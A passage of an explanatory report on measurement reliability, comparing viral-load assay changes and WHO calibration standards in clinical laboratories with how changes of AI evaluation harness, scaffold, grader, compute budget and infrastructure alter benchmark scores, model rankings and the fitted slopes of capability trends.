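A single test may also be a poor baseline, especially at low viral loads. In Vienna, 21 of the patients who exceeded 500 copies after the switch had a second test on the new assay. Six were then below 20, and only five were still above 500. A doctor who took the first result as the baseline would have seen a large fall in many of these patients, even though their treatment may not have changed. Two or more tests give a more reliable baseline, but they cost more and delay any decision about treatment.

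### What US laboratories must do

US federal regulations require a form of parallel testing in some laboratories. Under section 493.1281 of title 42 (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*), a laboratory that performs the same test with different methods or instruments, or at several sites, must determine about every six months how the results relate to one another, and must document the comparisons.

The rule is narrower than a doctor following a patient might want. It does not set a maximum difference between methods, require the laboratory to convert one method's results into the other's, or cover a patient who moves to an unrelated laboratory. A laboratory that retires its old assay before using the new one no longer has two methods to compare.

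A separate rule, section 493.1253, covers the introduction of a new test. Before reporting patient results from an unmodified test that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved, a laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's specifications for accuracy, precision and the range of reportable results. Because the rule doesn't require a comparison with the previous assay, a laboratory could satisfy it and still produce a jump in patients' recorded results when it changes assays. The regulations also require laboratories to keep a copy of each procedure with the dates they began and stopped using it, which can help a doctor trace such a jump.

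### International units

International standards are supposed to give assays a common scale, so that laboratories don't have to compare each pair of assays separately. *Reference materials and reference measuring systems* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains that WHO issues a batch of biological material and assigns it an arbitrary value in international units. Manufacturers and laboratories then use the material to calibrate their own assays.

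In *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016) show how this works for an Abbott assay for cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus. They diluted the WHO standard to 104,967 international units per millilitre, or 5.02 log10, and tested it repeatedly. The assay reports copies per millilitre, and its median result was 0.19 log10 lower. To convert results into international units, a laboratory therefore adds 0.19 to the log10 value, or multiplies the number of copies by 1.56.

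The conversion shifts all of an assay's results by the same amount on the log scale, so it can remove a constant offset between two assays but cannot narrow their limits of agreement.

HIV assays have used international units less. Of the assays that Sollis and colleagues reviewed, only one reported results in these units, and the manufacturer's conversion factor gave inconsistent results when the reviewers applied it to limits of agreement. In a study they cite, RealTime and TaqMan v2.0 gave results for the WHO HIV standard that fell on opposite sides of the expected value, about 0.6 log10 apart at roughly 200 copies per millilitre and 0.4 log10 apart at roughly 25,000. Calibrating both assays to the standard would close these gaps for the standard, but the same correction would work for patients' blood only if the assays responded to blood as they do to the standard.

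### Commutability

A reference material is commutable if it behaves like real patient samples in different assays. To test this, a laboratory measures a set of patient samples with two methods and works out how the results are related. It then measures the reference material with the same methods and checks whether the results fit that relationship. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers* (2024), an article about organisations that check laboratories' accuracy, gives a recommended minimum of 30 patient samples and advises including as many methods as possible.

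Jones and colleagues used a version of this test to compare measurements in plasma and whole blood, since laboratories monitor cytomegalovirus in both. They took plasma from 20 infected patients and diluted each sample in virus-free plasma and in virus-free whole blood. The Abbott assay gave similar results for both dilutions. When they diluted the WHO standard the same way, the results were about 0.4 log10 lower in whole blood than in plasma, outside the range predicted from the patient samples.

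Abbott calibrated the assay with the standard diluted in plasma. If it had used the standard diluted in whole blood, the correction for this shortfall would also have applied to patients' samples, making their whole-blood results about 2.5 times too high. Following the WHO instructions would have led to this error, because they told users to dilute the standard in the type of sample they were calibrating for.

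Proving that a material is commutable is difficult. According to the 2024 article, even 30 patients may not represent the full variety of samples, and two accepted statistical methods can give different answers for the same data. The article argues that commutability depends on the assays and criteria used in the study, so simply labeling a material "commutable" means little.

### Cytomegalovirus before and after the WHO standard

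Cytomegalovirus rarely harms healthy people but can cause severe illness in transplant patients, whose immune systems are weakened. Doctors monitor the viral load after a transplant to decide when to start antiviral treatment. Patients often have tests at more than one laboratory, so differences between laboratories can affect their care.

Before the standard existed, those differences were very large. For *Interlaboratory Comparison of Cytomegalovirus Viral Load Assays* (2009), Caliendo, Preiksaitis and colleagues sent identical samples to 33 laboratories in the United States, Canada and Europe. Depending on the sample, the highest result was between 100 and about 20,000 times the lowest (2.0 to 4.3 log10). Only 57.6% of results were within 0.5 log10 of the expected value. Results varied significantly less within a laboratory than between laboratories. *Multi-site PCR-based CMV viral load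 assessment* (2009) likewise found that each laboratory measured relative changes reliably, even though the numbers were not comparable between laboratories.

WHO introduced its first international standard for cytomegalovirus in 2010. *Are We There Yet?* (2016) reports how ten assays calibrated to it performed in six laboratories. For dilutions of the standard, 93.6% of results were within 0.5 log10 of the sample's average, compared with only 58.9% for plasma from transplant patients.

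The similar figures for 2009 (57.6%) and 2016 (58.9%) do not show that the standard had no effect, because the earlier study compared results with an expected value, the later one compared them with their average, and the two used different samples and laboratories. The 2016 study concluded that the standard had reduced variability, but not enough for meaningful comparisons between assays. *Evaluation of Microbiologics CMV verification panel for the quantitation of CMV DNA*, a 2026 letter by Sam, Hayden and colleagues, gives a similar assessment.

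*Inter-laboratory variability in cytomegalovirus DNA quantification* (Boutolleau, L'Honneur and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of calibration more directly by keeping the samples and laboratories the same. Seven laboratories, each with a different testing system, measured 30 patient samples twice. A laboratory's two results for the same sample differed by 0.08 log10 on average, whereas the median spread between laboratories was 1.02 log10, about tenfold. Recalculating all the results using the WHO standard reduced the spread for the standard itself from 1.18 to 0.38 log10, but for the patient samples only from 1.02 to 0.86.

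The likely reason is that the standard contains a different form of the virus from the one in patients' plasma. The standard is made from virus grown in cell culture and is mainly whole particles with complete genomes. In plasma, most of the viral DNA is in fragments, typically shorter than 300 base pairs (the unit of DNA length). PCR can copy its target only if the whole stretch between the two primers is intact, and a short target is more likely to survive fragmentation than a long one. Extraction methods also differ in how well they recover short fragments. In the 2016 study, assays with targets of 86 base pairs or fewer gave significantly higher results for patients than those with targets of 105 or more.

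Suppose two assays both measure the standard correctly, but a patient's DNA is so fragmented that one assay detects 80% of the target copies and the other detects 20%. Their results for that patient will differ fourfold, or 0.6 log10. Another patient's DNA may be less fragmented, so no single conversion factor will be right for both patients.

Rychert and colleagues assessed laboratories at several transplant centres and concluded that the laboratories' cytomegalovirus results were similar enough to compare, though their results for Epstein-Barr virus, another herpesvirus, were not. But they judged accuracy against the WHO standard, and the later studies show that assays with matching results on the standard can still give different results on patient samples. Boutolleau and colleagues regard HIV testing as better standardised than cytomegalovirus testing, so HIV patients would probably face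 less severe failures than these.

Boutolleau and colleagues still advise monitoring each patient in a single laboratory, or at least with the same assay, but acknowledge that this is often impractical. They suggest that laboratories sharing a patient could instead run the same control samples to measure the bias between their systems. They also recommend developing a standard made from fragmented DNA, although researchers would first need to establish how the fragmentation varies between patients.

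## How much the harness changes a model's score

An evaluator can measure the effect of a harness by running the same model on the same tasks under two harnesses, much as a laboratory tests one blood sample on two assays. If the harnesses differ in only one part, any difference in score beyond chance comes from that part.

### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA-Diamond is a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI compared four programs for running the test and found that each uses differently worded instructions. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of each token is, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tested OpenAI's gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw a similar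 spread when it repeated runs without changing anything. With so few questions, a single score near 77% can have a standard error of up to 3 points.

Temperature can have a much larger effect on an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that each involve fixing a reported fault in real software. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for such work, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2, another coding model, solved about 64% at both 0.2 and 0, though these settings are close together.

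### Noise between identical runs

Two runs with identical settings can give different scores, even at temperature 0, because the servers' calculations vary slightly. One changed token early in a task can lead the agent to a different solution.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. The formula for the smallest significant change in viral load, 2.77 times the standard deviation, also applies here. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two single runs must differ by about 4.2 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With an average of ten runs for each setup, a difference of 1.3 points is enough.

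Scores from small task sets are noisier. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how well agents serve simulated customers. The model scored 0.733, then 0.867 on an identical rerun, because it passed two tasks it had failed the first time. In the same experiment, switching between τ-bench's four scaffolds moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. All three models in the experiment did worst with the same scaffold, which suggests a real effect, but the difference between the best and worst scaffolds was not statistically significant for any model.

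*SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model's scores on three attempts at the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, even though the software it worked in started from the same state each time.

### The company serving the model

Many companies offer access to the same open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several on GPQA-Diamond through different companies, averaging four runs, and found that every model's scores differed between companies. Some companies rejected requests when busy, returned empty or incomplete answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

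In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. It normally removes such errors before publishing a score, so its own charts should be less affected. But companies served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Companies usually fix these faults over time, and evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, so the newest point on a trend line would tend to be too low.

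The interface through which the harness sends requests also matters: the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on τ-bench from using its own interface.

### The computing environment

A coding agent can fail a task because its environment supplies too little memory or processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points (p < 0.01) between the most and least generous setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic kept the model, harness software and tasks the same across six resource settings, according to gu-log's summary of the experiment, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026). The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% under the strictest setting, so some of the gain from extra resources came from preventing crashes.

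The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to choose resource limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then picked limits that did not affect the results. The same update repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy, so comparing a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 would not isolate the effect of the environment.

### The grader

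Like CORE-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had errors that lowered scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. They fixed instructions and environments as well as graders, so grader errors may not account for all 12 points.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues measured the effect of the grader alone by scoring the same attempts with two graders. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records, cleans them and submits the result. The original grader checks the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, while the new grader compares the records with the correct ones. GPT-5 scored 0.768 with the original grader and 1.000 with the new one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.523 with the original grader and 0.000 with the new one, because the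 original gave it credit for submissions with no correct records. These figures come from five attempts per model at one task, but they show that a poor grader can hide most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

### Large scaffold effects

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes these SWE-bench Pro figures from a leaderboard published by Morph. The top six models on that leaderboard were 4.9 points apart with SEAL, which is less than the 9.5-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores. Other settings may also have differed between these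 published scores.

Larger gaps appear when one of the scaffolds suits the tasks poorly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified with a specialised coding scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one. But a product built for coding is not always best. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with the Latch agent.

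In June 2026, Starace ran a more controlled comparison, published as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third writes a complete plan before carrying it out. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

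| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The 28-point gap is between 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This may be too large, because the software fault could have removed harder questions from the comparison. If the failed attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the gap does not measure how much dividing the work helped. Since a gap between the best and worst scores can't be negative, chance pushes it upwards, which could explain much of the 4- and 6-point gaps for GPT-5.5.

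Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true for the easier questions but not for the harder ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, found that the range of scores on SWE-bench Verified narrowed from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. Both results would make sense if the scaffold matters less once the tasks are easy for the model. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16).

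### Changing one mechanism inside a scaffold

Some of the largest effects come from how a harness handles a long record of earlier steps. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one coding harness. The modified version shortened old tool results as the model's input filled up, and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With an input limit of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

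Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built a scaffold with functions that they could switch off one at a time. When they switched off the function that summarised earlier steps, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on hospital administration tasks in a web browser fell from 44% to about 5%. The growing record of steps exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The same change barely affected the model's score on clinical calculations.

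Both experiments used tight input limits, which made these functions more important than usual. When Wang and colleagues ran five ready-made harnesses with the models' normal limits, the harnesses summarised earlier steps in only 2% to 5% of attempts.

### Small scaffold effects

Other controlled studies found much smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source coding harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They kept the time limit the same and the main instructions nearly identical, but let each harness use its own tools and ways of managing the work.

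| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, scores differ between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences are well within the margin of error. Even the largest has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. (The paper's breakdown of failures counts slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For Qwen, the interval for Goose minus OpenCode runs from −12 to +8 points.

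The harnesses differed much more clearly in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. If an evaluator gave every harness the same token budget, OpenCode would run out much sooner, which could lower its score.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that harness effects can be small, because it limits how large they could be. It compares Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on a coding task set called pool447. It measures 12 score differences between pairs of harnesses running the same model, and for eight of them the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. On a harder task set, the average differences between harnesses across seven models were at most 1.5 points. But each harness was best for two of the models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh.

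### Why the estimates differ so much

Wang and colleagues' study of ready-made harnesses suggests one reason. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the proportion of attempts that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. When every harness had answered a question, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Harnesses that reliably finish may therefore get similar scores, while one that runs out of time or fails to submit its work can score far lower. This would fit the small gaps between established coding harnesses.

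The measured effect of the harness also depends on which models are compared. Wang and colleagues divided the variation in scores into four parts. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, and the interaction between them, meaning that a harness suits some models better than others, for another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters as much as the model or more, but they limit this claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. The two positions are compatible, because the model accounts for more of the variation when a comparison includes both strong and weak models. On the patient-history questions, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness across all five of Wang and colleagues' models, but less across their three main models.

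### Whether rankings change

A harness could raise every model's score by 10 points without changing their order. This would distort a trend line that mixed two harnesses, but not a comparison between models tested with the same one. Rankings can change when a harness helps some models more than others.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October 2026 study, measured how well benchmarks rank models when the result is meant to hold for other tasks and scaffolds. Their formula gives a reliability between 0 and 1:

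reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. MT is the variance from different models doing better on different tasks, MS is the variance from different models doing better with different scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. The evaluator uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula omits any benefit a scaffold gives every model equally, because such a benefit doesn't change the models' ranking.

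Adding tasks reduces MT/t and E/(t × s) but does not change MS/s. If MS is as large as M and the evaluator uses only one scaffold, the reliability cannot exceed 0.5, no matter how many tasks there are.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The actual scores were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

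They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models. The estimates ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the same leaderboard and also found large differences between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, rankings were largely the same across scaffolds. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings with CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated, which seems to conflict with the high figure from Hardy and colleagues. One likely explanation is that the Claude Code results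 covered only Claude models, whereas Hardy and colleagues included 34 models whose abilities varied widely, making them easier to rank consistently.

Clear differences between models tend to remain when the test setup changes. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, the evidence was strong enough to order seven of ten pairs of models. The three models in the middle were too close to separate, and their order differed between two coding harnesses.

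But a scaffold can also create or remove a large gap between models. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview solved almost the same share of tasks with the R2E-Gym scaffold (34.9% and 34.4%). With the simpler nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. These are averages of ten runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there.

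### Whether different tasks get solved

Two harnesses can produce the same total by solving different tasks. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), a Qwen model solved 100 of 411 software issues with one harness and a different set of 101 with another. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern across the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on how well the scaffold suits the task than on how well the model suits it.

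Some of this difference would appear even if the harness stayed the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run with R2E-Gym. It would solve an estimated 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Two runs with the same setup would therefore solve noticeably different tasks, so an evaluator needs several runs with each harness to tell how much of the difference the harness causes.

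A harness that helps a model with long tasks and hurts it with short ones can change the model's time horizon without changing its percentage score, because the horizon depends on the length of the tasks the model solves.

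## How a change of harness alters the slope of a trend

Forecasters who extend a trend line care most about its slope, because the slope gives the doubling time. A harness that raised every model's score by the same amount would lift the line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the harness affects early and late models differently, which can happen in three ways. The evaluator may switch partway through the series to a harness that gives higher or lower scores. A new harness may raise newer models' scores and lower older models' scores, even if it makes no difference on average. Or a harness that never changes may suit successive generations of models progressively better or progressively worse.

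### The parts of a score

All three biases follow from one equation:

measured score = capability + harness offset + fit + noise

Capability is what the evaluator wants to track. The harness offset is the average difference a harness makes to the same models. Fit is the extra amount a particular model gains or loses because the harness suits it well or badly. Noise is the variation between identical runs. For time horizons, the terms add on a log scale, so an offset of one doubling means the harness doubles the horizons.

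Wang and colleagues used this equation to divide up the variation in their medical scores. They define a model's capability as its average score across the harnesses tested, so it depends partly on which harnesses the evaluator chose. Offset and fit together accounted for 40% of the variation on questions about long patient histories, a larger share than across all their tasks. An evaluator who has run each model in only one harness cannot separate capability, offset and fit, because many combinations of the three would give the same score.

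Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a poor fit between a model and a harness in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses. One harness, OpenHands, ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the required content.

The offset and the fit can both bias a slope. Noise only makes the slope less certain, provided that the noise is unrelated to the models' release dates.

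### A switch partway through the series

Suppose that models come out at even intervals over a period T. After a fraction f of that period, the evaluator switches to a harness that adds d to every later score. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of score and release date, divided by the variance of the release dates. For evenly spaced dates, the variance is T²/12. The average release dates before and after the switch are T/2 apart, wherever the switch falls, so the step adds f(1 − f) × d × T/2 to the covariance. Dividing this by the variance gives:

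added slope = 6f(1 − f)d / T

A change of harness that shifts scores by d alters the fitted slope most when it comes at the midpoint of the period. It then adds 1.5d/T to the slope, where T is the length of the period, so the fitted line rises by an extra 1.5d over the whole period.

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived the same formula for environmental records, where a new instrument or a change of site can shift all later readings. Their examples show that a step can create an entire trend. Ozone over Huancayo in Peru seemed to fall by 1.07 Dobson units (the usual measure of ozone overhead) per year between 1978 and 1992. When they allowed for a sudden drop of 11.3 units in November 1982, the remaining decline was 0.04 units per year, far smaller than its margin of error. This difference nearly matches the formula, by which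 a drop of that size a third of the way through the record should add a decline of about 1.06 units per year. In Albuquerque, an apparent fall in ultraviolet radiation of 0.85% per year became a slight rise after a similar adjustment. Weatherhead and colleagues did not know the cause of every step.

Suppose the true doubling time of AI time horizons is 6 months over a 24-month series, which is a slope of 1/6, or 0.167, doublings per month. After 12 months the evaluator adopts a harness that raises time horizons by 25%, a step of log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 doublings. The step adds 1.5 × 0.32 / 24 = 0.020 to the fitted slope, which becomes 0.187, so the fitted doubling time is 1 / 0.187, or about 5.4 months. If the new harness doubles time horizons, the step is one doubling, the fitted slope is 0.229 and the fitted doubling time is about 4.4 months.

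| Effect of the new harness on time horizons | Fitted doubling time, switch after 6 or 18 months | Fitted doubling time, switch after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 4.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Raises them by 25% | 5.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Lowers them by 20% | 6.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Halves them | 8.3 months | 9.6 months |

The formula applies to a large number of models. With n models, the effect on the slope is n/(n + 1) times as large, so with eight models the doubling time in the second case would be 4.5 months instead of 4.4.

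An evaluator who knows when the harness changed can remove this bias by including the step as a separate term in the fit. This makes the slope less certain, because a step and steady growth look similar in a short series. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that the extra term doubles the standard error of the slope if the switch comes at the midpoint, and raises it by about half if the switch comes a quarter or three quarters of the way through.

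The extra term can also remove real progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of fitting trends to four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. If an evaluator had changed harness just as these models arrived, they could not tell from the trend data alone how much of the jump came from the harness.

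### A new harness with no average effect

Suppose the evaluator in the 24-month example re-tests every model with a new harness. It lowers the oldest model's time horizon by 20% and raises the newest model's by 25%, and its effect changes steadily between them. On the log scale these effects average zero, so the harness has no offset. But the gap between the oldest and newest models grows by 0.64 doublings, and the fitted doubling time falls from 6 months to 5.2. Subtracting a constant from every score would not correct this, because it would shift every point equally and leave the slope unchanged.

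Correcting only the later scores can make the error worse. If the evaluator uses this harness only for models from the second year, the fitted doubling time is about 5.6 months. The evaluator might then run the first-year models in it, find that it lowers their horizons by about 11% on average, and raise the second-year results to compensate. Those results were already too high, so the fitted doubling time falls further, to 5.3 months. With any constant correction, the second-year models will still appear to improve too quickly relative to one another.

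A small average difference between harnesses can hide large differences for individual models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses. The harnesses' average scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next scored 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy, while deepseek-v4.1-flash showed no detectable difference between harnesses. With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

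Such differences bias a trend only if they are related to the models' release dates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found signs of this in published SWE-bench Verified scores. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.1 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but only 4.0 points higher with OpenHands. The older model scored 13.6 points higher with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent, while the newer one scored 5.5 points higher. These are leaderboard results, so other settings may have differed.

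Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a more complex harness, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.0 points for the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 for the strongest, though a change this small could be due to chance. For DeepSeek models, the lead was largest in the middle of the range. On ProgramBench, by contrast, where the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode could therefore flatten a trend on one task set and steepen it on another.

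The calculations done after a test can also change a trend's slope. Until March 2026, an unintended penalty in METR's curve fitting made every model's success curve slightly too shallow, which tended to shorten the time horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models changed less, so no single conversion factor could have corrected the old results.

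### One harness throughout

Keeping the same harness avoids a sudden jump in the trend, but the slope can still be wrong if the harness suits some models better than others. Suppose that a fixed harness suits each new model slightly less well, so that measured time horizons fall a further 2% below their true values each month. If the true doubling time is 6 months, the fitted doubling time will be about 7.3 months. After two years, the newest model's measured horizon will be 38% too low, but the chart won't reveal the error because the line will still be smooth.

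A fixed token budget can change the slope of a trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

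AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares this budget with one of 50 million tokens. For the most capable models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. According to the news site The Decoder, the doubling time was 40 to 50 days instead of 67 to 91. At the end of the trend, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

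AISI attributes the slower trend to longer tasks needing more tokens. Across its own tasks and METR's, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which only the newest models could otherwise complete. The slower trend accurately describes progress with 2.5 million tokens, but it understates what models can do with a larger budget.

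The size of this effect depends on the task set. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same scaffold. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. The two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. The sample had only 12 problems, so these figures are rough. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, so a fixed budget above that level would barely have affected the trend.

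WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, and a restrictive harness may also explain this result. Models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on this kind of setup. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

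Using the same harness throughout can also bias the slope upward. If developers train their models to work in that harness, the evaluator will measure improvements in the models' fit to it as well as in their capability. The fitted trend will then be steeper than in a harness that the developers had ignored.

### When a switch matters little

The effect of a single step depends on its size relative to the growth over the whole series. If true capability grows by G doublings, a step of d doublings at the midpoint raises the fitted slope by a proportion of 1.5d/G. In the 24-month example G is 4, so a harness that doubles time horizons makes the slope 37.5% too steep. Over six years of growth at the same rate, G is 12 and the error falls to 12.5%, which gives a fitted doubling time of 5.3 months, compared with 4.4 months in the 24-month example.

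The trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to models from 2019 to early 2025 covers almost 11 doublings of time horizon. If a change of harness had raised time horizons by 25% halfway through, it would have shortened the estimated doubling time of 207 days by only about nine days, well within its confidence interval.

Forecasters often fit a line to a short period to see whether progress has recently sped up. With 12 months of data and a true doubling time of 6 months, a harness change that raises measured performance by 25% at the midpoint gives a fitted doubling time of 4.8 months, which could look like an acceleration.

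A longer series does not help if the harness keeps changing in the same direction. The effects add up, so many small improvements to the harness could bias the slope upward. If those improvements raise time horizons by 2% a month, a true doubling time of 6 months will appear as 5.1 months. A fixed harness can also bias the slope if it suits each generation progressively better or worse.

A switch also matters less when only ranking two models. In the 24-month example, two models released a year apart differ by two doublings, a factor of four, so a 25% offset cannot reverse their order.

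However, differences in how well models fit a harness can reverse the order of models that are close in ability. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. With a simpler harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The average score of all five models was only 4.4 points lower with PI than with OpenHands.

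## What METR and Epoch AI found when they changed their test setups

METR's January 2026 revision changed both its tasks and its evaluation software, and METR published enough results to roughly separate the two effects. In March METR corrected its analysis, and in November it extended the trend with new tasks. Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

### The January 2026 revision

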